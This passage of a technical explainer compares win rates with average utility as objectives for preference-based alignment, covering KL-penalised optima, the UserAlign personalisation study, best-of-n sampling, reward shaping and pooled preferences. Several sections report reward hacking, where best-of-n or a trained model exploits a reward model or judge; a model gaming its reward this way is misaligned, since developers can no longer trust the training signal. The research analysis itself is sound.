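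The proof considers one baseline response b at a time. For any b, the response with the highest reward has the highest value of σ(r(y) − r(b)), and therefore of h applied to that probability. Since the same response is best against every b, it is best on average, however often each b occurs. For example, if the baseline is the chicken half the time, the pasta 30% of the time and the risotto 20%, the risotto has a win rate of 72% and the curry 64%. The argument works for any strictly increasing link function, not just the logistic function.

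The formal statement also requires rewards to be finite and the model to be able to give a top response to every prompt, which a trained network may not be able to do. The proposition does not establish how to rank policies that fall short of the optimum, which is why, in the earlier comparison, replacing the win rate with average log odds could reverse the order of two imperfect models.

It also stops applying once developers add a KL penalty, as they usually do in training. Zhang and Ranganath show that the optimal policy is then proportional to

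π₀(y | x) · exp(E[h(P(y ≻ b | x))] / β),

where π₀ is the starting model, E averages over baseline responses and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model suggests chicken, pasta and risotto with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the baseline is the chicken, and β is 0.2. If h leaves the win rate unchanged, the best policy suggests the risotto 45% of the time. If h is the log odds, it suggests the risotto 97% of the time. Both policies favour the same dinner, but the starting model's habits have far more influence on one than on the other.

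### Choosing the best response and measuring how good it is

Even where the equivalence holds, it applies only to the ranking of responses. A developer can use win rates to find the best response, but once that response is well ahead of the baseline, its win rate is a poor measure of how good it is. Against a baseline of utility 0, doubling a response's utility from 4 to 8 raises its win rate only from 98.2% to 99.97%.

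Such differences are also hard to estimate. The number of comparisons needed to measure a utility difference to within a standard error of half a unit grows quickly:

| Utility above the baseline | Win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 1 | 73.1% | about 20 |
| 2 | 88.1% | about 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | about 230 |
| 8 | 99.97% | about 12,000 |

These figures use the standard large-sample approximation under the Bradley-Terry model. They grow because a tiny change in a probability near 100% corresponds to a large change in utility. Bower and Balzano encounter the same problem in their theory, where the bound on estimation error grows exponentially with the largest utility difference between two items.

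This also affects the choice of response, because developers can only estimate win rates. Suppose a user compares each of the two strong responses with the baseline 20 times. There is a 69% chance that both win all 20 comparisons, which leaves the developer no basis for preferring one over the other. If the user compares them directly, the better one wins 98.2% of the time, so a few comparisons are enough to identify it. A weak baseline helps show whether a response is an improvement, but choosing between two large improvements calls for a stronger baseline or a direct comparison.

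### How UserAlign finds a user's favourite response

UserAlign relies on the equivalence to personalise a response after only a few questions. The system generates a pool of candidate responses to the user's prompt and looks for the one with the highest win rate against the greedy response. Pădurean and colleagues assume the Bradley-Terry model with a utility that is a weighted sum of features:

U(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + θ₂φ₂(y) + … + θ_d φ_d(y).

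The φs describe the response and are known. The weights θ describe the user and are not. In the simplest of their food experiments there are two features, spiciness and how plant-based the dish is, each between −1 and 1. Suppose a user's weights are −1 for spice and 2 for plants. A curry that scores 0.5 and 1 has utility 1.5, a mild risotto that scores −1 and 0.5 has utility 2, and a mild roast chicken that scores −1 and −1 has utility −1. By the argument above, the risotto has the highest win rate against any baseline, so the goal becomes

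y* = argmax U(y),

the response in the pool with the highest utility, and the baseline has disappeared. UserAlign therefore doesn't have to show the baseline to the user while it searches. It can ask about whichever pairs from the pool are most informative.

Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the weights from the user's answers so far by maximum likelihood, and make the response with the highest estimated utility the current favourite.
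2. Work out which other weights are still plausible.
3. Find the rival that could be furthest ahead of the favourite, in utility, under any plausible weights.
4. If even that rival could be ahead by no more than a threshold ε, stop and return the favourite. Otherwise, ask the user to choose between the two and start again.

Suppose the risotto is the current favourite. Under the plausible weights, the steak could be at most 0.8 units better than the risotto, and the curry at most 0.3 units better. If ε is 0.1, UserAlign has the user choose between the risotto and the steak, because the steak could be better by the larger amount.

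The theoretical version counts weights as plausible if they fit the answers almost as well as the best estimate. Pădurean and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights stay in this plausible set throughout. So if no plausible weights put another response more than ε ahead of the returned one, the true weights don't either, and the returned response is within ε of the best in the pool. The researchers also prove an upper limit on the number of questions. This limit grows slightly faster than the square of the pool's size and, for small ε, can grow roughly with 1/ε².

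In practice this version learns far too slowly. After ten answers, with 64 features and the paper's settings (δ = 0.05 and weights of total length at most 3), the formula keeps any weights whose loss is within about 690 of the best. Under the paper's assumptions, each answer can separate two sets of weights by a loss of at most 3, so ten answers can't rule out any weights. In tests on food questions with simulated users, this version always reached the limit of 199 comparisons when ε was 0.5 or less.

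The practical version treats every answer as consistent and free of error. If the user prefers the risotto to the curry, it discards all weights that would give the curry a higher utility, such as 2 for spice and 1 for plants. Each answer therefore divides the space of possible weights with a plane through the origin and rules out the weights on one side. If no weights fit all the answers, UserAlign uses the maximum-likelihood estimate instead.

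Users make mistakes, and a single one can eliminate the true weights. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, ten answers are all correct only 35% of the time. Pădurean and colleagues reply that users in short sessions on one task usually have clear and stable preferences. People also mostly make mistakes when they value two responses almost equally, so choosing the wrong one loses little utility. In their two-feature experiment, the method performed well even with simulated users who chose inconsistently, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

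The assumption also fits poorly with the stated goal. If the user's choices are always consistent, any response better than the greedy one would meet that goal. UserAlign keeps searching for the response with the highest utility, which is a better and more demanding goal than the stated one.

The simulated results show how little a win rate reflects this extra effort. The simulated users were language models playing a described persona and answering at temperature zero. On food questions with ε at 0.5, UserAlign reached a 100% win rate after an average of 11.4 comparisons. With ε at 0, it used 19.1 comparisons and reached 98.7%. The extra comparisons may have found better responses, but the win rate could not increase because it was already 100% with fewer comparisons.

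A comparison with a simpler method supports the same conclusion. The simpler method collects a user's preferences on 20 randomly chosen pairs of responses, fits the same utility model and picks the response with the highest estimated utility. Its win rate against the baseline was 90.0%, only 8.7 points below UserAlign's, but when the simulated users compared the two methods' choices directly, UserAlign won 96.7% of the time. The paper doesn't explain how cases where both methods chose the same response were counted, so the 96.7% may be inflated.

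### The study with 960 participants

Pădurean and colleagues also tested UserAlign on 960 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, randomly assigning them to food questions or to requests for images, such as concept art for a video game hero. Half the participants read a short description of a persona and chose on its behalf, while the others followed their own taste. Participants made ten comparisons for food or twenty for images, without being told whether UserAlign or the simpler method was choosing the pairs. They then compared the greedy baseline with each of the method's final selection, its selection from halfway through and a random response from the pool. There were 120 sessions for each combination of method, task and instructions.

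| Win rate of the final selection against the baseline | Food, persona | Food, own taste | Images, persona | Images, own taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 89.2% | 85.8% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| Randomly chosen pairs | 78.3% | 76.7% | 81.5% | 79.2% |
| Random response, no questions | 44.2% | 43.8% | 46.9% | 42.3% |

Random responses beat the greedy response about 44% of the time, so the greedy response was slightly better than a typical response in the pool. The high scores therefore aren't due to a weak baseline. Most of the improvement came early. After five comparisons on food, UserAlign had reached 82.5% with a persona and 79.2% without one.

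Asking people what they like clearly helped in every condition, but the evidence that UserAlign's choice of pairs matters is less consistent. For food with a persona, UserAlign's lead over randomly chosen pairs is about 2.3 standard errors. For images judged by the participants' own taste, the lead is 3.2 points with a standard error of about 5, which could easily be chance.

Part of UserAlign's lead could also come from familiarity. Every pair it shows includes the current favourite, so participants may have chosen the final selection several times before comparing it with the baseline, and may choose it again partly out of habit. With randomly chosen pairs, each response appears only once on average. Showing the baseline equally often in the earlier pairs would have tested whether familiarity contributed to the lead.

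The participants never rated their satisfaction. According to the instructions in the appendix, they only chose between two options, in both the search and the final evaluation. In the persona condition, they chose the option that better fitted the persona, so the 89.2% and 90.0% reflect their judgments of what suited someone else. Only the 85.8% and 82.4% concern people's own preferences, and even those participants didn't cook the dinner or use the image. The study provides good evidence that a few questions lead to a response people would choose over the default. It can't show how much better they thought it was, whether they would have been happy with the default, or whether the improvement was worth about seven and a half minutes of their time.

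The final win rate also doesn't measure the quality of the responses people see along the way. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) points out that UserAlign reports the win rate of its final response and the number of questions, but not how far the responses it displayed fell short of the user's favourite. The paper adds up that shortfall over every pair shown. If the best response has utility 1 and the system shows responses worth 0.9 and 0.3, the shortfall for that question is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. The paper's method also uses earlier users' choices to make better guesses about new users, whereas UserAlign starts from nothing each time. In tests with simulated students, the method removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable shortfall from showing random pairs.

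Finally, UserAlign's objective is the win rate for one user and one prompt, but each participant compared the final selection with the baseline only once. For food, 103 of 120 people (85.8%) chose UserAlign's suggestion. Each of the 120 may have had an 86% chance of choosing it, or 103 may always have chosen it and 17 never. The result is an average over people and questions, and the proof that the highest win rate identifies the best response doesn't cover such averages.

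## What the objective rewards when it is averaged over prompts and random outputs

Developers typically train one model to answer many prompts, and the model usually draws its responses at random, so its win rate is averaged over both prompts and responses. Even with a single user whose utilities never change, the policy with the highest average win rate may have a lower average utility than another policy.

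### Small wins and large losses

Suppose two prompts are equally common and the baseline response has utility 0 on both. Policy P's responses have utility 1 on both prompts, while policy Q's have utility 3 on one and −0.5 on the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, P wins 73.1% of comparisons on both prompts. Q wins 95.3% on one and 37.8% on the other, an average of 66.5%. P has the higher win rate even though its average utility is 1 and Q's is 1.25.

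The shape of the logistic curve explains the difference. At win rate w its slope is w(1 − w), so a small gain in utility raises the win rate most when the response is level with the baseline, where the slope is 0.25. The slope falls to 0.20 when the response is 1 unit ahead and to 0.018 when it is 4 units ahead. Above the baseline the curve is concave, so each further unit adds less than the one before. Compared with P, Q gains 2 units on its good prompt, which raises the win rate there by 22 percentage points, and loses 1.5 units on the other, which lowers the win rate there by 35 points.

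The curve is convex below the baseline, so each further unit of lost utility lowers the win rate by less than the one before. Suppose policy R is 2 units worse than the baseline on both prompts, while policy S matches the baseline on one and is 4.5 units worse on the other. S has a lower average utility than R (−2.25 versus −2) but more than twice the win rate (25.5% versus 11.9%). This is because S is almost certain to lose on the second prompt, and once that is so, losing by a wider margin barely lowers its win rate.

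The same arithmetic applies to random outputs for a single prompt. Suppose one system always suggests a dinner 1 unit better than the baseline. Another suggests a dinner 1.5 units better 95% of the time, but 5% of the time it suggests one that makes the user ill, with a utility of −20. The second system has the higher win rate, 77.7% against 73.1%, because a response can lose only one comparison, however bad it is. Its average utility is only 0.43, compared with 1 for the first system.

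This conflict arises only between imperfect policies, because a policy that always gave the user's favourite response would come first on both measures.

Average utility isn't obviously the better measure either. It counts a unit of utility equally on every prompt, but the Bradley-Terry model sets that unit by how consistently the user chooses, not by how much the choice matters. A user may always prefer one font to another and hardly care, yet hesitate between two medical treatments and care a great deal. Win rate also gives the font choice too much weight, but it limits how much any one prompt can contribute.

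### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty also keeps a policy from always giving the best response. To find the policy that does best under the penalty, let g(y) be the score of response y, such as its win rate. For one prompt, the developer chooses π to maximise

Σ π(y) g(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the starting model. The first sum is the average score and the second is the KL divergence. Because g(y) equals β log exp(g(y)/β), the two sums combine into

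−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(g(y)/β))].

Let Z be the total of π₀(y) exp(g(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z gives a probability distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(g(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. To obtain it, the developer multiplies each response's starting probability by the exponential of its scaled score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

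In the earlier dinner example, with β at 0.2, the best policy suggested the risotto 45% of the time when the score was the win rate and 97% of the time when it was the log odds. Most of that gap comes from the scores' units. Near the baseline, one more unit of utility adds 1 to the log odds but only about 0.25 to the win rate, so the same β restrains the policy much less when the score is the log odds. If the developer compensates by raising β to 0.8 for the log odds, the best policy suggests the risotto 52% of the time. The remaining difference, 52% against 45%, comes from the shape of the win-rate curve.

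### Win rate, log odds and the logarithm

The function h that converts a preference probability p into a score has three common forms: p itself, which gives the win rate, the log odds log(p/(1 − p)), and the logarithm log p. The table shows how each form changes a response's probability relative to the baseline response's, compared with the starting model. With penalties of β = 0.25 for the win rate, 1 for the log odds and 0.5 for the logarithm, all three agree when the difference in utility is small.

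| Utility relative to the baseline | Log odds | Win rate | Logarithm of win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | × 0.0003 | × 0.14 | × 0.0000004 |
| −4 | × 0.018 | × 0.15 | × 0.0013 |
| −2 | × 0.14 | × 0.22 | × 0.057 |
| 0 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 2 | × 7.4 | × 4.6 | × 3.1 |
| 4 | × 55 | × 6.9 | × 3.9 |
| 8 | × 2,981 | × 7.4 | × 4.0 |

The log odds limit neither gains nor losses, and under the Bradley-Terry model maximising them is the same as ordinary reward maximisation. The win rate limits both, so at this penalty even a very bad response keeps about 14% of its starting probability relative to the baseline response. The logarithm of the win rate limits gains but not losses, so it ranks P above Q, as the win rate does, and R above S, as average utility does.

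In 2023, Azar and colleagues proposed using the identity as h. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that they started from a general objective with a KL penalty, where h can be any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, using the logit as h gives the same best policy as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Using the identity does not require the Bradley-Terry model to hold.

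*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises their main argument for the identity, which concerns nearly certain preferences. Suppose a user compares the curry with the chicken three times and picks the curry each time. The estimated preference probability is 100% and the log odds are infinite, so the best policy under a log-odds objective never suggests the chicken, however strong the KL penalty. Three choices are poor evidence for such an extreme policy. With the identity and β at 0.25, optimisation multiplies the probability of a response that always wins, relative to one that always loses, by at most e⁴, or about 55.

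The resulting training method, identity preference optimization, aims to raise the log of the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's by a fixed amount, 1/(2β), from its starting value for each stored pair. Zhang and Ranganath still group it with DPO as a method whose training loss can improve without the model's win rate improving.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue for the logarithm in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call a response good if the judge prefers it to a reference response, and their target is the distribution of the starting model's responses given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to π₀(y) · P(y is good). In the dinner example, sampling from the target means drawing a suggestion from the starting model, showing it to the user beside the chicken, and repeating until the user prefers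 the suggestion. This raises the risotto's probability from 20% to 27%. For the formula for π* to give this target with β = 1, the score has to be the logarithm of the win rate. Other values of β make the preference for good responses stronger or weaker.

Two responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999 illustrate the effect. With β at 1, the log odds favour the second by a factor of 10, although a person might barely notice a difference and a reward model probably couldn't detect it reliably. The logarithm and the identity each favour it by a factor of only 1.01. For two poor responses with win rates of 0.01 and 0.001, the logarithm favours the better one by a factor of 10 and the identity by only 1.01, so developers who worry mainly about very bad responses have a good reason to choose the logarithm.

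The choice also matters when developers add up scores for different qualities. Suppose one response beats its references with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. Their summed log odds are equal, so the second response's strength makes up for its weakness. Summing the logarithms of the probabilities favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, and summing the win rates favours it by a factor of 1.4.

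Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both of their tests, training with the logarithm gave higher win rates than training with the untransformed reward at the same KL divergence. One test measured how often responses beat the starting model's 85th percentile for helpfulness. Their training used that same percentile as its reference, which probably helped their method. The other test compared responses with random ones from the starting model.

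Limiting gains can even increase average utility under a KL penalty, according to Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. Their example is a model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2. With β at 1, training on the user's true utilities raises the neutral answer to only 23%, for an average utility of 1.23. Training on scores of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 69%, for an average of 1.69. They prove that, if scores must stay between 0 and some maximum, the best scheme gives the maximum to every response above a certain utility and 0 to those below it.

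When a user always picks the better response, the win rate against a single baseline is such a scheme, with the cut-off at the baseline's utility. The theorem puts the best cut-off at the trained policy's average utility, so the ideal baseline would be about as good as the trained model's typical response. But much of the improvement in the example comes from moving further from the starting model. Scores of 0 and 3 have the same effect as the user's own utilities with β cut to a third, and the KL divergence rises from 0.07 to 1.00. The derivation above implies that, for a single prompt and a given divergence, no score can produce a higher average utility than utility itself.

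### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also raise the win rate without training. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n responses from the starting model, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. If the reward model always agrees with the user and no two responses tie, the returned response beats a fresh draw from the starting model with probability n/(n + 1). The fresh draw wins only if it is the best of all n + 1 responses, and since each is equally likely to be the best, this happens with probability 1/(n + 1).

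Gui and colleagues compared this result with the highest win rate that any policy could reach at the same KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 2 it is log 2 − 1/2, and for n = 4 it is log 4 − 3/4. Their formulas give the following values:

| n | Win rate against the starting model | KL divergence | Highest win rate at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.193 | 67.6% |
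| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 | 80.4% |

The gap is largest at n = 2 and always below one percentage point, so best-of-n is nearly optimal for this trade-off. If q is the share of the starting model's responses that are worse than y, best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by nqⁿ⁻¹, while the exact optimum multiplies it by a constant times e^(cq), where c depends on the penalty. With n = 4, a response of median quality becomes half as likely and the very best response four times as likely.

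The assumption that responses don't tie is reasonable for long answers but not for short ones. Suppose the starting model suggests chicken, pasta and risotto with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the user always prefers risotto to pasta and pasta to chicken. Many comparisons are then between identical suggestions. If each of these counts as half a win, the win rate is 64% for best-of-2 and 77% for best-of-4. The divergences, 0.14 and 0.56, are also smaller than they would be without ties.

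In these results the baseline is a distribution rather than a fixed response such as the greedy one, so a response's win rate is its rank among the model's own samples. That rank doesn't measure how far apart the samples are in utility. Suppose the starting model's responses have utilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 on one prompt and between 0 and 10 on another. Best-of-4 ranks equally high on both, and a user who always picks the better response would prefer it to a random draw 80% of the time. But its average gain over a random draw is 0.03 units on the first prompt and 3 units on the second. The size of the gain would affect the choices of a user who follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that user would prefer best-of-4 only about 51% of the time on the first prompt.

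The same kind of baseline also works for a user who doesn't always choose the same response from a given pair. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that estimating the win rate doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers only need to estimate the preference probability for the pairs that can occur.

Best-of-n has to generate n responses for every answer it returns, so Gui and colleagues trained a model to imitate it. Training on the winning responses alone helped only marginally, so their method uses both the best and the worst of each n responses. They also caution that KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed, because their estimates of it didn't reflect the differences in response length mentioned earlier.

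### What happens when the reward model is wrong

When the reward model is flawed, drawing more samples can lower the true win rate, even though the formula n/(n + 1) always increases with n. Suppose the reward model ranks responses as the user would, except that it scores the worst 1% highest. It then misorders only about 2% of random pairs. With n = 4, a bad response rarely appears among the candidates, and the true win rate is 77%. The win rate peaks at about 82% when n is around 10. With n = 100, at least one bad response appears 63% of the time, the system always selects a bad one when this happens, and the win rate falls to 37%. This is an example of reward hacking, in which optimization exploits the reward model's errors.

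Earlier theoretical work, which measured a reward model by its squared error and a policy by its average true reward, concluded that best-of-n was not optimal. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead measure the reward model by how often it misjudges a random pair, and the policy by its win rate. Under their assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best win rate possible for a given number of samples. They also propose a version with an added penalty and prove that its performance doesn't decline as n grows.

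The result depends on judging policies by win rate. As Sriraman and Block show, a small error rate on pairs doesn't guarantee a small loss of average reward. In the example above, the 1% of bad responses could have a utility of −1 or −1,000 without changing either the reward model's error rate or the policy's win rate.

### Training for the way a model will be used

The policy with the highest ordinary win rate may perform poorly if the system later applies best-of-n to its outputs. Suppose model A always produces a response at the 70th percentile of the starting model's samples, while model B produces one at the 95th percentile half the time and one at the 35th the other half. Against a single draw from the starting model, A wins 70% of the time and B wins 65%. If each model instead submits the best of four responses, and the starting model does the same, B beats the starting model 76% of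 the time and A beats it only 24%, because B almost always has a 95th-percentile response among its four. If they all submit their worst of four, A beats the starting model 99% of the time and B beats it 83%.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method for such cases. For each prompt, the method draws 100 responses from the starting model and replaces a new response's reward with its rank among them. With 95% probability, the estimated ranks of all possible responses are within 14 percentage points of their true ranks. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever the reward model's scale, so the researchers could find the best training score on simple simulated models and then use it on real ones.

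The rank and its logarithm are both nearly optimal scores for an ordinary win rate. Best-of-n is the optimal policy under a KL penalty when the score is log q and β is 1/(n − 1). Neither score is optimal for best-of-4, where e^(10q), which puts great weight on the very best responses, came close to the optimum. For worst-of-4, which represents an attacker who tries several times to provoke a harmful response, a score of −e^(−10q) did well because it puts the weight on the worst responses.

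In tests, the method improved win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries when both models used best-of-n, and by up to 5% for harmlessness under worst-of-n. A larger model judged these comparisons, and its judgments matched human preferences only about 77% of the time. The direction of the results fits the theory, but some of the smaller gains may not reflect human preferences.

### Using pairwise wins as the training reward

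Several recent methods use wins directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses σ(r − r_ref), where r is the reward model's score for the new response and r_ref is its score for a response from the starting model. This is the reward model's predicted win rate under the Bradley-Terry model, so h is the identity. By default, the method averages this reward over ten reference responses, although one was enough for good performance.

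They trained a 2-billion-parameter model and compared it with the starting model on AlpacaEval, correcting for length. The model trained on the predicted win rate won 70.8% of comparisons. The model trained on the untransformed reward won 0.1%, because it had learned to exploit the reward model. Training on the logarithmic score of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues gave 47.6%, but this doesn't cleanly compare the logarithm with the identity, because that score used a reference at the 85th percentile instead of ordinary samples. Rescaling the reward by its running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, so much of the benefit may come from limiting the reward in some way.

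Fu and colleagues found that limiting the reward mainly made training more stable. It kept training from collapsing but did little to raise the best win rate reached along the way. Reinforcement learning often trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unreliable. Limiting the reward helped less with an algorithm that has no critic, and with one of the four models they tested. These results agree with Zhang and Ranganath's earlier finding that optimization difficulties matter more than the choice of h. Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons themselves and preferred the trained model's response 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the judge model's 68.5%.

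These results support using wins to protect against a faulty reward model. Whether users value large gains is a separate question. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) isolates the protective effect in image generation. It converts a reward model's scores for a group of images into each image's win rate against the rest of the group. Training on the raw scores made the images drift towards a dark style. Training on win rates from the same scores greatly reduced the drift, so a better reward model can't explain the improvement.

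A win rate within a group has no fixed baseline, though. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also rewards each response by its average preference score against the other samples in its group, which come from the model in training, so the opponents improve as the model does. If the score is a win rate, it averages 50% in every group throughout training, and developers need a separate fixed baseline to see whether the model has improved.

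The simplest form of the method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This division partly undoes the flattening of the logistic curve. If two responses to one prompt have win rates of 98% and 99%, and two responses to another have 30% and 70%, GRPO gives both pairs the same adjusted rewards, −1 and +1. Using win rate as the reward in GRPO therefore puts far more weight on small differences near 100% than maximising the average win rate would, including differences that are only noise.

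Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using GRPO with a fixed baseline in a large commercial model. The company stored one baseline response for each prompt, and a judge model rated each new response against it on five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. The company converted these ratings to scores from 0 to 1. Because strong wins score higher than slight ones, the average score is not a win rate. The judge always saw the two responses to a given prompt in the same order, so any preference for one position affected every score in the group equally, and GRPO removed it by subtracting the group's average.

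Reflection AI had trouble with saturation. When the baseline responses were too easy to beat, rewards were near their maximum from the start. Responses from mid-sized models were hard enough to beat at first but too easy by the end of training. The company also tried using the judge's internal preference scores, but these gave nearly the maximum reward for marginal improvements, or for none, so a reward near the maximum can reflect the judge's overconfidence rather than a much better response.

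The first version of the training collapsed when the model learned to exploit the judge. The second used stronger judges and stronger baseline responses, but the model stopped improving early. The third corrected more of the ways the model exploited the judge, and the model's scores rose throughout training. The company also penalised long answers and unnecessary follow-up questions. Its automated evaluation predicted that the finished model would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, a rival model, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the evaluation predicted how often the raters would prefer the model, but it doesn't show whether the wins were large or small.

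## Why the most often preferred response can be worse on average when preferences differ

For a single user, a policy that always gives the user's favourite response has both the highest win rate and the highest average utility. But developers usually train one model for many users and pool the users' comparisons into one win rate. When users have different favourites, the response with the highest pooled win rate can have lower average utility than the baseline it beats.

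### How a pooled win rate hides large losses

Let L be a response's utility for a user minus the baseline response's utility for the same user. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the user prefers the response with probability σ(L), where σ is the logistic function. If a developer asks many users once each, the share who prefer the response estimates E[σ(L)], where E is the average over users. The difference in average utility between the response and the baseline is E[L]. Because σ is nonlinear, E[σ(L)] can be above one half while E[L] is below zero.

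| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Utility relative to the baseline | +1 for 70% of users, −4 for 30% | +0.05 for everyone |
| Pooled win rate | 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 51.7% | 51.2% |
| Average utility relative to the baseline | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 | +0.05 |

A developer who maximises the pooled win rate would choose A, although its average utility is lower than B's and even the baseline's. The users who dislike A already reject it 98% of the time. If they disliked it twice as much, average utility would fall from −0.5 to −1.7, but the win rate would fall by only half a percentage point.

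These two win rates are so close that a developer would need more than 100,000 comparisons to tell them apart. But a response can also have a much higher win rate and still be worse on average. For example, a response that gives 90% of users +2 and the other 10% −20 wins 79% of comparisons, but its average is −0.2.

The pooled win rate is a better guide to average utility when users choose more erratically. Noisier choices bring L closer to zero, where the logistic curve is almost straight (σ(L) ≈ ½ + L/4), so averaging σ(L) across users ranks responses almost as average utility does. If the same users' choices were four times as noisy, every value of L would shrink to a quarter of its size, and A would win 47.4% of comparisons and B 50.3%, which is the correct order.

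At the other extreme, users always choose the response they prefer. The win rate is then the share of users who prefer a response to the baseline, regardless of how much each user gains or loses. A's win rate is 70%, and would be even if the other 30% of users lost 4,000 units each. B's win rate is 100% because everyone finds it slightly better than the baseline, although 70% of users would choose A over B.

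In the UserAlign study, 103 of 120 people preferred UserAlign's dinner suggestion to the greedy response. If each of them gained one unit of utility, the other 17 would have to lose more than about six units each for the suggestions to be worse on average. Losses that large are unlikely over a dinner suggestion, but medical or financial advice could easily cause them.

### Hidden context, including within one user

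Disagreement between people is only one source of the problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the training data. Examples include the day of the week, the standard a rater was applying, passing errors of judgment, and the rater's identity if developers pool the judgments anonymously.

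A single user whose preferences vary can produce the same numbers as a divided population. Suppose response A is an elaborate recipe. On 70% of evenings the user has time to cook and values it 1 unit above the baseline. On the other 30% the user comes home late and values it 4 units below. Over many evenings, A wins 51.7% of comparisons with the baseline, but its average value is 0.5 units below it. This case is easier to fix than disagreement between people, because the system can ask how much time the user has and treat the two kinds of evening as different prompts.

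Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons still rank responses by average utility if hidden context adds an independent random amount to each response's utility, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The probability of a win then depends only on the difference in average utility, so win rate against a fixed baseline ranks responses correctly. The same-distribution assumption fails for responses A and B because users disagree widely about A and not at all about B.

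The paper's main example is an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying, with a utility of −0.1, while the other 20% value it at +5. The average utility is +0.92, but if users always choose what they prefer, only 20% choose the information. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the information wins 58% of comparisons, because the high-income users hardly care and split almost evenly. So the harm from pooling users' preferences depends on how consistently a nearly indifferent majority chooses.

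### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Developers who train a reward model usually fit a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, this ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another response from the pool. A win rate against a fixed baseline is the extreme case in which every response faces the same opponent.

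The Borda count can favour a response that few people like best. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO ranks responses by Borda count too, and give an example about the length of summaries:

| Share of users | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| One third | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
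| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so it has the highest Borda count. It would also have the highest win rate against the short summary as a fixed baseline, since the long one would win exactly 50%. The margin is tiny, but training with enough data would still push the model towards a length that two thirds of users find mediocre. The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer puts in the pool, much as a win rate depends on the baseline.

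Siththaranjan and colleagues found a practical case in a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, without indicating in the data which standard applied. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, with a safe and a harmful response to each. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%.

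They then trained a reward model that estimates a range of utilities for each response, and scored responses by the value near the bottom of the range. This reduced the share of harmful preferences to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method doesn't require a record of which standard each rater used. It doesn't maximise average utility, because it penalises any response whose utility differs between the raters' standards.

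### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst that pooling can do. They put each user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that the user prefers y to z with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(z))), where k measures how consistently users choose. A method's distortion is the largest possible value, over all populations of users, of

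(highest average utility that any policy could achieve) / (average utility of the policy the method returns).

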